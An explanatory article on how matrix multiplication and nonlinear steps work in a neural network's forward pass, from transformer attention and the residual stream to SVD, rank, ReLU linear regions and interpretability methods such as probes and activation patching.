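# Matrix multiplication in a neural network's forward pass, and where computation and information accumulate

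## What a forward pass is, and three questions about where its work is done

A forward pass is the computation that turns a neural network's input into an output. The network represents the input as a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes it through a sequence of layers. A typical layer multiplies the vector by a matrix (a rectangular table of numbers) and then applies a nonlinear function, one that does more than scale and add. The resulting vector is the next layer's input. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how the matrices should change, but answering a question with a trained model takes only forward passes.

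A forward pass uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the entries of the matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Activations are the vectors that the network computes on the way from an input to its output, so they change with the input. For example, a unit with weights (2, −1) computes 2·3 − 1·1 = 5 for the input (3, 1) and 2·1 − 1·4 = −2 for the input (1, 4). ReLU, the nonlinear function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, then leaves the 5 unchanged and turns the −2 into 0.

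The distinction between weights and activations matters for any claim about where a model stores something. If a model can name the capital of France whenever someone asks, its weights must contain that fact in some form, but only its activations carry the information that someone has just asked about France. *Formulation*, a set of course notes by Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), contrasts analyses of the weights, which hold for every input and need no forward pass, with the more common method of running a model on inputs and examining its activations. Where information accumulates during a forward pass is a question about activations, though the weights determine what happens to them.

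### One prompt through a transformer

The main case here is the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in *Speech and Language Processing* as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer language model takes a text and computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and each of its five words is one token.

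GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 12,288 numbers and 96 layers, according to the course notes *Transformers*. Newer models use variants of the same parts but have the same basic structure.

The model first looks up each of the prompt's five tokens in the embedding matrix, which contains one vector for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-3 also adds a second vector to each one to encode the token's position in the sequence. The prompt is now five vectors of 12,288 numbers each, or 61,440 numbers in all. None of these vectors reflects the surrounding words yet, so "capital" would start from the same vector at the same position in a text about capital punishment.

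From here on, the model keeps one vector for each token position. These vectors make up the residual stream. Every layer adds its output to them, so the grid of five vectors keeps its shape through all 96 layers. Each layer has an attention block, made up of several attention heads, followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. By convention, a component "reads" from the residual stream when it multiplies the vector there by one of its matrices, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its result.

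An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. The last position in the prompt starts with the vector for "is", which by itself gives no hint of Paris, but a head can add one by copying from earlier positions.

1. It multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value for that position.
2. It takes the dot product of the query at "is" with the key at every position up to and including "is" (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add), and divides by the square root of the key's length. This gives one number per position.
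3. A function called softmax turns these numbers into positive proportions that sum to 1.
4. The head averages the value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the vector at "is".

If "France" receives a proportion of 0.9, most of what arrives at "is" comes from the vector at "France". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that where a head copies from is separable from what it copies. Queries and keys determine the source positions, and the value matrix and the final matrix determine the content. The heads in a layer operate in parallel, each on a small part of the space (often 64 or 128 dimensions), and the layer adds their outputs. A head can't copy from later positions, so the vector at "France" never receives anything from "is".

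The MLP block transforms the vector at one token position through a matrix, a nonlinearity and a second matrix. In symbols it computes W₂·σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the vector at that position, W₁ and W₂ are the matrices, σ is the nonlinear function and b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets. The first matrix typically makes the vector four times as long, which would be 49,152 numbers at GPT-3's width, and the second brings it back to the original length so that the model can add it to the residual stream. The block applies the same matrices at every position and combines nothing across positions. Whatever an MLP block at "is" computes about France, an attention head must have brought the material there first. (Each block also normalises the vector before reading it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models,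 leave this step out of their equations, since for a fixed input it comes close to a rescaling that the neighbouring matrices can absorb.)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by the unembedding matrix, which produces a score for each of the 50,257 tokens. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their sum. With a vocabulary of only three tokens and scores of 5 for "Paris", 3 for "Lyon" and 1 for "a", the probabilities would be 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The software around the model then selects a token, appends it to the prompt and starts the next forward pass, so a 100-token answer takes 100 passes.

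Only the vector at the last position enters the final multiplication. Anything the model computed at "France" affects the next token only to the extent that attention heads copied it to later positions.

### Probes and interventions

Most of the evidence about what happens between the embedding and the unembedding comes from two methods. One is the probe, a small model, often just a matrix and an offset, that researchers train to predict some property of the input from the activations at a chosen place in the network. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the property can be decoded from those activations, but the network may not depend on it.

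An intervention changes an activation during a forward pass and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The resulting change in the output measures the intervention's effect. In activation patching, a common version, a researcher might take an activation from a run on "The capital of Italy is", insert it at the same place in the run on "The capital of France is", and see whether the score for "Rome" rises and the score for "Paris" falls.

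### Where the work is done: three questions

Asking where a forward pass does its work means asking at least three questions. Where does the model carry out its operations? Where in the activations is a given piece of information present? And where is that information in a form that later layers use?

The three questions can have different answers even in ordinary settings. Suppose a restaurant's bookkeeper adds up the day's receipts in the back office, writes the total on a whiteboard in the kitchen and locks a copy in a drawer. The addition happens at the bookkeeper's desk. Information about the total is on the whiteboard, in the drawer and also in the box of receipts, which determined the total before anyone added them up. The chef looks only at the whiteboard when deciding how much fish to order. Nobody reads the copy in the drawer, although it is in the right form. The chef could get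 at the receipts but does not use the information in that form.

We can answer much of the question about operations from a transformer's architecture. The heads, the MLP blocks and the unembedding multiply and apply nonlinear functions, while the residual stream, in the words of Elhage and colleagues, "doesn't do any processing itself". The architecture doesn't show which of the many heads and blocks matter for a particular result. A simple first step is to split the score for "Paris" into a sum with one direct contribution from each component, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out. This is possible because every component adds its output to the stream and the unembedding is a linear map (a function that preserves sums and scalings of vectors). The sum leaves out indirect contributions. For example, a head that copied "France" to the last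 position in an early layer may add little to the score directly and still have made a later block's large contribution possible.

Information can be present in a model's activations before the model has worked it out. Given the weights, the prompt fixes every later activation in a forward pass, so the five embeddings already determine how the model will score "Paris" before the first layer runs. A probe powerful enough to repeat the model's whole computation could extract that score from the embeddings, but its success would not show what the model had worked out by that point. This is one reason to keep probes simple. Barez and colleagues add that a complicated probe may compute a property itself from whatever signals it finds, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe as much as the activations.

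Whether the network uses a piece of information depends on the computation that follows. The next component begins with a matrix multiplication, so it can readily access information in some arrangements, while others would take several more steps to unpack. Even conveniently arranged information may go unused if no later matrix responds to it. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing, which a probe can find although no later computation uses it. Probes alone cannot distinguish this from information the network does use, so claims about use need interventions.

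### Two positions on intermediate results

To complete "The currency of the country whose capital is Paris is", a model would seem to need an intermediate result, France, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper, defends a version of the view that such results pass through a small set of representations that many components write to and read from. The paper calls this set a workspace, a term borrowed from a theory of how information becomes available for reasoning and speech in the human brain. The argument for expecting a workspace in a language model is that it saves computation. If "France" has a common format, the components that find currencies, languages and capitals can all read the same representation, and the model can compute it once instead of once for each purpose. The paper concedes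 that the analogy also gives some reason for doubt, because neuroscientists link the brain's workspace closely to recurrent activity, in which signals loop back, and a single forward pass has no loops.

The other view is that information is spread over many directions, layers and token positions, none of them privileged. Several features of transformers suggest this, though it is not really the thesis of any one paper. Every token position has a vector of the same length in every layer, every component adds to it in the same way, and the architecture reserves no region for intermediate results. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the residual stream, along with all the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so no single coordinate has a special role by design. Barez and colleagues note that transformers usually have more capacity than their tasks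 require and can represent the same information redundantly, in many components and in ways that vary with the input. On this view, a component with a strong effect on the output may still be a small part of the mechanism.

The two positions can both be partly true. The rotation argument concerns the coordinate axes and doesn't rule out that training has made some directions far more important than others, since those directions would rotate with everything else. The workspace claim covers only a fraction of what a model does, because *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* places its privileged set on top of much more automatic processing. A model might well route some intermediate results through shared representations, in some layers and for some tasks, and handle the rest through circuits that share very little.

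Whether a model holds one shared representation of France or several affects what we should expect from interventions. If many components read one shared representation, replacing it with Italy should change the answers about currency, language and capital together, and changes of similar size elsewhere in the activations should affect those answers much less. If the model holds many copies, or a separate version for each purpose, replacing one of them should leave most of these answers unchanged. The second outcome is harder to interpret. When an intervention has no effect, the model may not use the information at that place, or it may use another copy.

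## What multiplying by a matrix does to a vector

Multiplying by a matrix turns one vector into another by a linear map. A function f from vectors to vectors is a linear map if it satisfies two conditions for all vectors u and v and every number c:

- f(u + v) = f(u) + f(v)
- f(cu) = c·f(u)

Setting c to 0 shows that a linear map sends the zero vector to the zero vector. Many layers also add a constant offset, which breaks this rule, but the difference is minor. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model without offsets can reproduce one with them if its vectors contain an extra entry that always equals 1, because the offsets then become one more column of the matrix.

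### Columns, rows and products

The matrix M = [[1, 2], [1, 3]], where each inner bracket is a row, sends the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) to its columns, (1, 1) and (2, 3). These columns determine where M sends every other vector in the plane, because each is a weighted sum of the basis vectors. For example, (3, 1) is 3·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1), so M sends it to 3·(1, 1) + 1·(2, 3) = (5, 6). The same argument works for any linear map, which is why each one has a matrix.

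Computing the output from the matrix's rows gives the same result. Each entry of the output is the dot product of one row with the input: 1·3 + 2·1 = 5 and 1·3 + 3·1 = 6. A dot product equals the row's length times the distance that the input extends along the row's direction. Each row therefore measures the input along one direction, and any part of the input perpendicular to that direction doesn't affect the measurement. The first matrix in one of GPT-3's MLP blocks takes tens of thousands of these measurements at once.

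The matrix product BA applies A first and then B, and we find its columns by applying B to each column of A. The order usually matters. If we double (1, 0) horizontally and then turn it a quarter circle anticlockwise, we get (0, 2). If we turn it first, it points straight up, so the horizontal doubling leaves it at (0, 1).

### Rotate, stretch, rotate

The matrix A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. These two perpendicular vectors are enough to work out what A does to any other vector. For instance, (3, 1) is 2·(1, 1) + (1, −1), so A sends it to 2·(3, 3) + (1, −1) = (7, 5).

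Every matrix has a description of this kind, the singular value decomposition. It splits the map into three steps, which for A and the input (3, 1) are:

1. Rotate the input so that the special directions line up with the coordinate axes. Here that means a turn of 45 degrees clockwise, which takes (3, 1) to about (2.83, −1.41).
2. Stretch each axis by its own factor, called a singular value. The singular values of A are 3 and 1, so the vector becomes (8.49, −1.41).
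3. Rotate again. Turning 45 degrees anticlockwise gives (7, 5).

Singular values are never negative, and some matrices need a reflection as well as a rotation. If the input and output have different lengths, the middle step also drops coordinates or adds zeros. The second rotation of A undoes the first, but in most matrices the two are unrelated, so a horizontal vector can come out pointing in any direction. The matrix turns a circle of inputs into an ellipse, and each singular value is the length of one of the ellipse's semi-axes divided by the circle's radius.

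A loses no information, because its inverse, [[2/3, −1/3], [−1/3, 2/3]], turns (7, 5) back into (3, 1). Before the multiplication, a later component could get the original 3 by reading the first entry. Afterwards, it has to add the two entries with weights 2/3 and −1/3. A also changes the relative size of differences between inputs, tripling those along (1, 1) and leaving those along (1, −1) unchanged.

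### Rank, null space and lost information

Other matrices lose information. The matrix B = [[1, 1], [1, 1]] adds the two entries of its input and outputs the sum twice, so it sends both (3, 1) and (2, 2) to (4, 4). No later step that receives only this output can determine which of the two inputs produced it.

The two inputs differ by (1, −1), which B sends to (0, 0). The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors it sends to zero, which for B is every multiple of (1, −1). Adding any vector from the null space to an input leaves the output unchanged. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its outputs, and it equals the number of singular values above zero. B has singular values 2 and 0, so its rank is 1. For any matrix, the rank and the dimension of the null space add up to the number of entries in the input.

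Trained matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero, but they often have very small ones. If we change B slightly, to [[1.01, 1], [1, 1.01]], its singular values become 2.01 and 0.01, and the two inputs go to (4.03, 4.01) and (4.02, 4.02). The difference between them is now a hundredth of its former size, and a later matrix would have to amplify it a hundredfold to restore it. For cases like this, *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) defines an effective rank, the smallest number of singular values whose squares make up a chosen share of the sum of all the squares. The altered B has rank 2, but its effective rank is 1 at any threshold up to 99.99%.

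### Why a stack of linear layers equals one matrix

Suppose a network applies A and then B with nothing in between. B sends both columns of A, (2, 1) and (1, 2), to (3, 3), so BA = [[3, 3], [3, 3]]. Applying A to (3, 1) gives (7, 5), and applying B to (7, 5) gives (12, 12). Multiplying (3, 1) by BA gives the same result in one step.

The same thing happens with any two linear maps f and g. Applying both to a sum gives g(f(u + v)) = g(f(u) + f(v)) = g(f(u)) + g(f(v)), and applying both to a scaled vector gives g(f(cu)) = g(c·f(u)) = c·g(f(u)). The combined map satisfies both conditions, so it is linear and has a single matrix. Each additional layer multiplies this matrix by another one, so any number of layers still reduces to a single matrix. Adding offsets doesn't change this, because W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), which is again one matrix and one offset. The rank of the combined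 matrix can't exceed the lowest rank in the stack, so later layers can't restore the rank lost at a layer like B.

A purely linear stack therefore can't make the effect of one part of the input depend on another part. Suppose a network has to score short phrases as positive or negative. The first input is 1 if the phrase contains "not", and the second is 1 if the adjective is "good" and 0 if it is "bad". Then "good" is (0, 1), "not bad" is (1, 0), "bad" is (0, 0) and "not good" is (1, 1). The vectors for the two positive phrases add up to (1, 1), and so do the vectors for the two negative ones, so any linear map plus an offset gives the two positive scores the same sum as the two negative scores. No choice of weights can put both positive phrases above both negative ones, and adding more linear layers doesn't change this. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a text on the links between signal recovery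 and deep learning, concludes that linear networks are "of limited use for general machine learning problems."

Researchers still study deep linear networks because depth changes how they train. Suppose one network has a single weight w that must learn the value 1, and another uses the product of two weights, w₁·w₂, instead. Both can represent the same functions, but gradient descent changes w in proportion to the remaining error, while it changes w₁ in proportion to the error times w₂, and w₂ in proportion to the error times w₁. If w₁ and w₂ both start at 0.01, their product initially grows about 5,000 times more slowly than a single weight starting from the same value as the product, then speeds up as the weights grow. The product also has perfect solutions at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but not at their midpoint, (0, 0). The loss is therefore non-convex, one of several features that *Gradient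 Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) lists as common to deep linear networks and ordinary deep ones.

In larger linear networks that start from small weights, the directions that matter most for the task tend to grow first, so the combined matrix can be close to low-rank at some stages of training. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) reports that earlier work found depth to favor low-rank maps. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) says that networks with more than two layers have a further mechanism that separates the growth of different directions. The number of layers can therefore affect which matrix a linear network learns, even though a single matrix could replace the layers after training.

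### Reading along one direction, writing along another

The simplest nonzero matrices have rank 1. Each is the outer product of two vectors, u and v, with the entry uᵢvⱼ in row i and column j. Multiplying it by an input x gives (v·x)u. The dot product v·x measures the input along v, and the output is u scaled by that number. For example, if v = (1, −1), the dot product is the first entry of x minus the second. With u = (0, 2), the matrix is [[0, 0], [2, −2]], and it sends (3, 1) to 2·(0, 2) = (0, 4).

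The singular value decomposition expresses any matrix as a sum of such read-write pairs, one for each singular value above zero. For A, the sum is [[1.5, 1.5], [1.5, 1.5]] + [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]]. The first part reads and writes along (1, 1) with strength 3, and the second reads and writes along (1, −1) with strength 1.

The rank of a matrix helps describe what an attention head copies. If W_V is the head's value matrix and W_O is the output matrix that follows it, a position with the vector x adds W_O·W_V·x, multiplied by its attention proportion, to the head's output. The combined matrix W_O·W_V is as wide as the residual stream, but its rank can't exceed the head size, because the intermediate vector W_V·x has only that many entries.

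The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two open-weight models with a residual stream of 2,880 dimensions and, in each layer, 64 heads of size 64. Written out in full, one head's W_O·W_V would have about 8.3 million entries, but its rank is at most 64. Its null space therefore has at least 2,816 dimensions, so a head that attends to "France" can't copy any information about France that lies entirely in that space.

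In OpenAI's design, the 64 heads in a layer share eight sets of keys and values, with eight heads using each set. The heads in a group have different queries and output matrices, but they all read content along the same 64 directions. Together, the layer's heads can read content from any one position along at most 8 × 64 = 512 directions, fewer than if each head had its own values.

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses this decomposition to study attention heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It treats one set of singular vectors as the directions a head reads from, the other set as the directions it writes to, and each singular value as the strength of the connection. How much a head writes for a particular input depends on the attention proportion and how far the input extends along the reading direction, as well as on the weights.

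The singular value decomposition is one of many ways to split a matrix into rank-one parts. Its reading directions must be perpendicular to one another, and so must its writing directions, but this constraint may not match how a model uses the matrix. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a decomposition that can have more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, and chooses the parts by their effect on the model's output. The paper applies this method to the 24 matrices inside the layers of a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the roughly 10,000 parts that remained in use, an average of 205 mattered at any one token position.

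That would mean the model needs only about 2% of its read-write pairs for a given token, though the decomposition is far from exact. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with only the parts that mattered at each position, its prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. They also found that parts of the attention matrices typically spanned several heads, so a single head may not be the right unit for locating an operation.

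### Is a network "just matrix multiplication"?

People sometimes say that a language model is just matrix multiplication or linear algebra, and this is largely true. Nearly all of the 116.8 billion parameters in gpt-oss-120b are entries of matrices, and most of the arithmetic in a forward pass is multiplying vectors by those matrices. The remaining operations are also simple.

If the model only multiplied by fixed matrices, its 36 layers could be replaced by a single matrix. The nonlinear steps between the multiplications prevent this. In the gpt-oss models, these steps include normalization, the softmax in each attention head, the nonlinear function in each MLP block, and a selection step that chooses four of the available MLPs for each token.

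Matrix multiplication covers two different operations in a forward pass. Multiplying an activation by a weight matrix is linear, but attention also multiplies activations by other activations. If we removed the softmax and the normalization from a head and doubled every vector in the residual stream, the queries, keys and values would all double, and the head's output would be eight times as large, whereas a linear map's output would only double. Elhage and colleagues describe a way to isolate this effect in a simplified transformer without MLP blocks or normalization. They record the attention proportions from one run and hold them fixed in a second, which makes the output scores a linear function of the input tokens. All of the nonlinearity in such a model therefore comes from how the attention proportions depend on the input.

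A complete list of the operations would leave most of the model's behavior unexplained. The online essay *Aren't AIs "just math"?* makes this point by comparing neural networks with LEGO models, where anyone can see how the simple parts produce the whole. Nobody can yet see this for a large network, although the essay says it could be possible. A model with random weights performs the same kinds of multiplication as a trained one but produces gibberish, so an explanation of the trained model's answers has to involve the particular numbers in its matrices.

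## What the nonlinear steps add

No stack of linear layers can score both "good" and "not bad" above both "bad" and "not good". Adding two ReLUs is enough, because they let the network apply different matrices to different inputs.

### ReLU as a set of switches

Suppose a layer computes ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the input, W is a matrix and b is a vector of offsets. Each row of W, together with its offset, belongs to one unit. A unit is on if its entry of Wx + b is positive and off if ReLU sets that entry to zero. For a given input, the layer's output is therefore S(Wx + b), where S is a matrix with a 1 on its diagonal for each unit that is on and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying by a fixed S is linear, so the layer is nonlinear only because S depends on the input.

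For a network with two such layers and a final matrix, the output is

y = W₃S₂(W₂S₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Once an input fixes S₁ and S₂, the product W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁ is an ordinary matrix and the terms without x add up to a constant, so for that input the network multiplies x by one matrix and adds a constant, as a linear stack would. A small enough change to the input usually flips no switches, so the same matrix and constant apply to nearby inputs. ReLU networks are therefore piecewise linear. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) defines a linear region as a connected set of inputs, as large as possible, on which the network is linear (a constant offset is allowed).

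The Jacobian of a function at a given input is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. A linear map's Jacobian is its own matrix at every input. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian is W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁, which is constant within each linear region and changes abruptly at the boundaries between regions.

### Exclusive-or with two units

The scoring problem for the four phrases is a version of exclusive-or, the function that equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. As before, x₁ is 1 if the phrase contains "not" and x₂ is 1 if the adjective is "good". This network solves it:

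- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = h₁ − 2h₂

| Phrase | Input (x₁, x₂) | Before ReLU | Hidden layer (h₁, h₂) | Score y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| not bad | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| good | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| not good | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The four inputs map to only three points (h₁, h₂) in the hidden layer, with "not bad" and "good" both at (1, 0). These two coincide because the first matrix, the rank-one matrix B = [[1, 1], [1, 1]] from the previous section, keeps only the sum of its inputs. The difference between them can't be recovered in later layers, but the score doesn't depend on it.

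ReLU instead changes which points a linear score can rank highest. Before ReLU, the points (0, −1), (1, 0) and (2, 1) are equally spaced on a straight line, so any linear score gives the middle point the average of the other two scores. ReLU moves (0, −1) to (0, 0) and leaves the other two unchanged. The points now form a triangle, and the weights 1 and −2 give (1, 0) the highest score.

The Jacobian shows how the effect of one input depends on the other. At (0.9, 0), only the first unit is on, so y = x₁ + x₂ and the Jacobian is (1, 1). Raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the score by 0.01. At (0.9, 0.9), both units are on, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2 − x₁ − x₂ and the Jacobian is (−1, −1). The same increase in x₁ now lowers the score by 0.01. Where x₁ + x₂ is negative, both units are off and the Jacobian is (0, 0).

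### Folding, and how many pieces a network can have

Layers can reuse each other's bends. The standard example is the tent map, t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. It sends both 0.25 and 0.75 to 0.5, much as folding a strip of paper in half and stretching it back to its old length would put two points in one place. Any operation that later layers apply to 0.5 therefore applies to both inputs.

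Applying t twice gives a graph with two peaks and four straight pieces, and each further application doubles the number of pieces. Ten layers of two ReLUs therefore produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1. A single layer of twenty ReLUs produces at most 21, because each unit bends the graph at only one point. A single layer would need at least 1,023 units to match the deep network.

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, used this construction to prove that some functions need far fewer units in a network with many layers than in one with few. As *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015) summarizes the result, k narrow layers can produce a function that oscillates about 2ᵏ times, and much shallower networks can't approximate it unless their width grows faster than any polynomial in k. That paper also proves that, for certain functions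 of many inputs, a two-layer network needs exponentially more units than a three-layer one.

Folding also works in higher dimensions. A layer that replaces (x₁, x₂) with (|x₁|, |x₂|) folds the plane along both axes and lays its four quadrants on top of one another. Four ReLUs are enough, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Montúfar and colleagues showed that the maximum number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth, because every later computation repeats in each of the overlapping areas. They also showed that a network with N units has at most 2ᴺ linear regions, because it has at most 2ᴺ on-off patterns.

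These results concern the best possible weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions that Telgarsky's theorem doesn't show that practical tasks have such a structure, or that training would find the compact deep solution if they did. The number of pieces also depends heavily on the weights. If the tent's peak had a height of 0.4 instead of 1, every later layer would receive values below ½, where the tent has no bend, and the graph would have two pieces no matter how many layers followed. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) discusses how much the behavior of such repeated maps can vary with their parameters. Montúfar and colleagues point out that a small enough change to the weights never reduces the number of regions, so random weights have some chance, possibly very small, of reaching any attainable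 number.

Networks in practice have far fewer pieces. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, counted activation regions, the sets of inputs that share one on-off pattern. A network has at least as many activation regions as linear regions, because two patterns can produce the same linear function. They proved that, for random weights, the average number of activation regions in a given volume of input space has an upper bound that doesn't include depth. The bound is (T·N)ᵈ/d!, where N is the number of units, d is the number of inputs and T is a constant.

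In some of their experiments, Hanin and Rolnick trained networks with three layers of 32 units on images of handwritten digits. Along a straight line through the input space, such a network could in principle have up to 33³ = 35,937 pieces, since each layer can multiply the number by at most 33. They found about 96, roughly one per unit, before, during and after training. The number rose only slightly when they scrambled the labels so that the network had to memorize its examples, which should favor having more pieces. For random points in a plane, they predicted 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and training again changed the count by only a small factor.

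Their explanation is that a unit adds many pieces only if it switches on and off repeatedly as the input moves along a line. This requires its value to swing widely or its offset to fall within a narrow range, and neither is likely at the start of training or easy to learn. They conclude that depth may help more with training than with the range of functions a network can express. However, their networks were small, and they had not confirmed that the proof extends to architectures such as transformers, whose layers add their outputs to a running sum.

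### How layers change the shape of a class

Counting pieces describes the function a network computes. We can also follow how a whole class of inputs, such as all images of the digit 3, changes as it passes through the layers. Topology is useful here because it studies the properties a shape keeps when it is stretched or bent without tearing or gluing, such as the number of separate parts and the number of holes.

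Olah (2014), in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, considered a network that has to separate the points of a disc from those of a ring around it. His layers used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. If such a layer has two units and an invertible matrix, every step has a continuous inverse, so the layer can stretch the plane but can't cut or fold it. The disc stays inside the ring through any number of these layers, so no straight line separates them at the end. A matrix without an inverse doesn't help, because it flattens the plane onto a line or a point and mixes the two sets of points.

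In Olah's experiment, a network of this kind reached 80% accuracy but couldn't fully solve the problem. Adding more layers doesn't fix this, but adding a third unit makes the problem easy, since a layer can then lift the disc out of the ring's plane and a flat surface can pass between them.

Olah's proof doesn't apply to ReLU, which has no inverse because it sends every negative number to zero. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether this matters in practice. They trained networks to almost perfect accuracy on simulated and real data, then estimated the Betti numbers of each class after every layer. Betti numbers count a shape's separate parts and its holes of each dimension. In one example, a network with three ReLUs per layer had to pick out five disks in a square. The class made up of the disks went from five parts to four, then two, then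 one.

Across more than 10,000 experiments, the classes nearly always ended in the simplest possible form, one part without holes, which is not very surprising for networks that separate two classes almost without error. The comparison between activation functions is more informative. ReLU networks simplified the classes in fewer layers than networks using tanh or leaky ReLU, a variant that shrinks negative numbers instead of erasing them. With invertible matrices, tanh networks couldn't change the topology at all in exact arithmetic, and they changed it in practice only because computers round values near −1 and 1. Most of the simplification happened in the later layers, especially in shallow networks. *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that deep ReLU networks can separate classes with exponentially larger Betti numbers than shallow ones can.

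It is unclear how much of this applies to a language model, which has tens of thousands of possible next tokens rather than two classes to separate. Olah has since become doubtful himself. In a comment on the essay *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), he wrote that topology hadn't helped him much after a decade of work, and that he had more success treating features as directions in a network's activations.

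### Attention as a matrix that the input chooses

ReLU only turns the rows of a fixed matrix on or off, whereas an attention head computes a new matrix for every input. For "The capital of France is", the head's proportions form a five-by-five table, with one row for each position that receives information. The row for "is" might be (0.02, 0.05, 0.01, 0.90, 0.02), with the 0.90 under "France". The head multiplies its value vectors by this table. A different prompt would produce a different table, but W_O·W_V would stay the same.

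Softmax varies smoothly, so the table has no on and off positions, and even a small change in an embedding usually alters every proportion slightly. Self-attention therefore isn't piecewise linear, as noted in *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* (2026), which uses linear regions to compare architectures.

Some theorists replace the transformer with a piecewise linear approximation. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) builds an idealized transformer in which attention heads route coordinates and MLP blocks fold them. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) proves that the number of linear regions transformers can attain grows exponentially with depth. Like the results from 2014 and 2015, both concern what some choice of weights could achieve, not how many regions trained models have.

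Most recent language models also use smooth functions in their MLP blocks, such as Swish, which multiplies a number x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a factor that rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 as x increases. An input of 2 gets a factor of 0.88 and becomes 1.76, while −2 gets a factor of 0.12 and becomes −0.24. Normalization is another nonlinear step. In a common form, it divides a vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become about (0.85, 1.13), whereas a linear map would make the second output twice the first. With all these steps, a transformer's Jacobian generally changes from each input to the next, while a ReLU network's Jacobian is constant within regions of its input space.

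### One prediction as an exact linear map

Even so, we can write a language model's computation on a single prompt as a linear map. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) shows how to do this for models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with up to 14 billion parameters. The method works because each nonlinear step has the form A(x)·x. A(x) is the dimmer's factor in Swish, one divided by the divisor in normalization, and the table of proportions in attention.

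Golden runs the model on a prompt, records every A(x) and treats them all as constants. This leaves a chain of fixed matrices, which multiply out to one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results gives the vector that the model passes to its unembedding. For the prompts Golden tested, the relative error was below 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of the computer's precision.

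Golden's matrices reproduce the output itself, while the ordinary Jacobian predicts the effect of small changes in the input. Swish alone shows the difference. At x = 2, the recorded factor is 0.88, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct output, 1.76. The slope of Swish at 2 is about 1.09, because increasing x also increases the factor. Multiplying the slope by 2 gives 2.18, which is wrong, but the slope correctly predicts that raising x by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.011. In Golden's tests, the ordinary Jacobian did not come close to reconstructing the output.

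The existence of an exact linear map is not very informative. For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/|x|² sends x to y, whatever function produced y. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the model's own weights and recorded settings. They divide the output into contributions from individual tokens, and Golden can compute the matrices layer by layer.

For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the main output directions in the later layers of Qwen 3 14B corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "only", the last of which was the model's prediction. The matrices were also close to low-rank, so a few directions accounted for most of each one. Golden takes this as evidence that language models operate in very low-dimensional spaces. But this finding covers single prompts, and a model could use a few directions for each prompt but thousands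 across all prompts.

In a pilot test, Golden took the matrices from an intermediate layer of Qwen 3 8B for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and added their output to the same layer's activations while the model continued "Here is a painting of the". The model then described the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests that the matrices contain information about the phrase that later layers can use, although the paper gives only one such example for each of three models.

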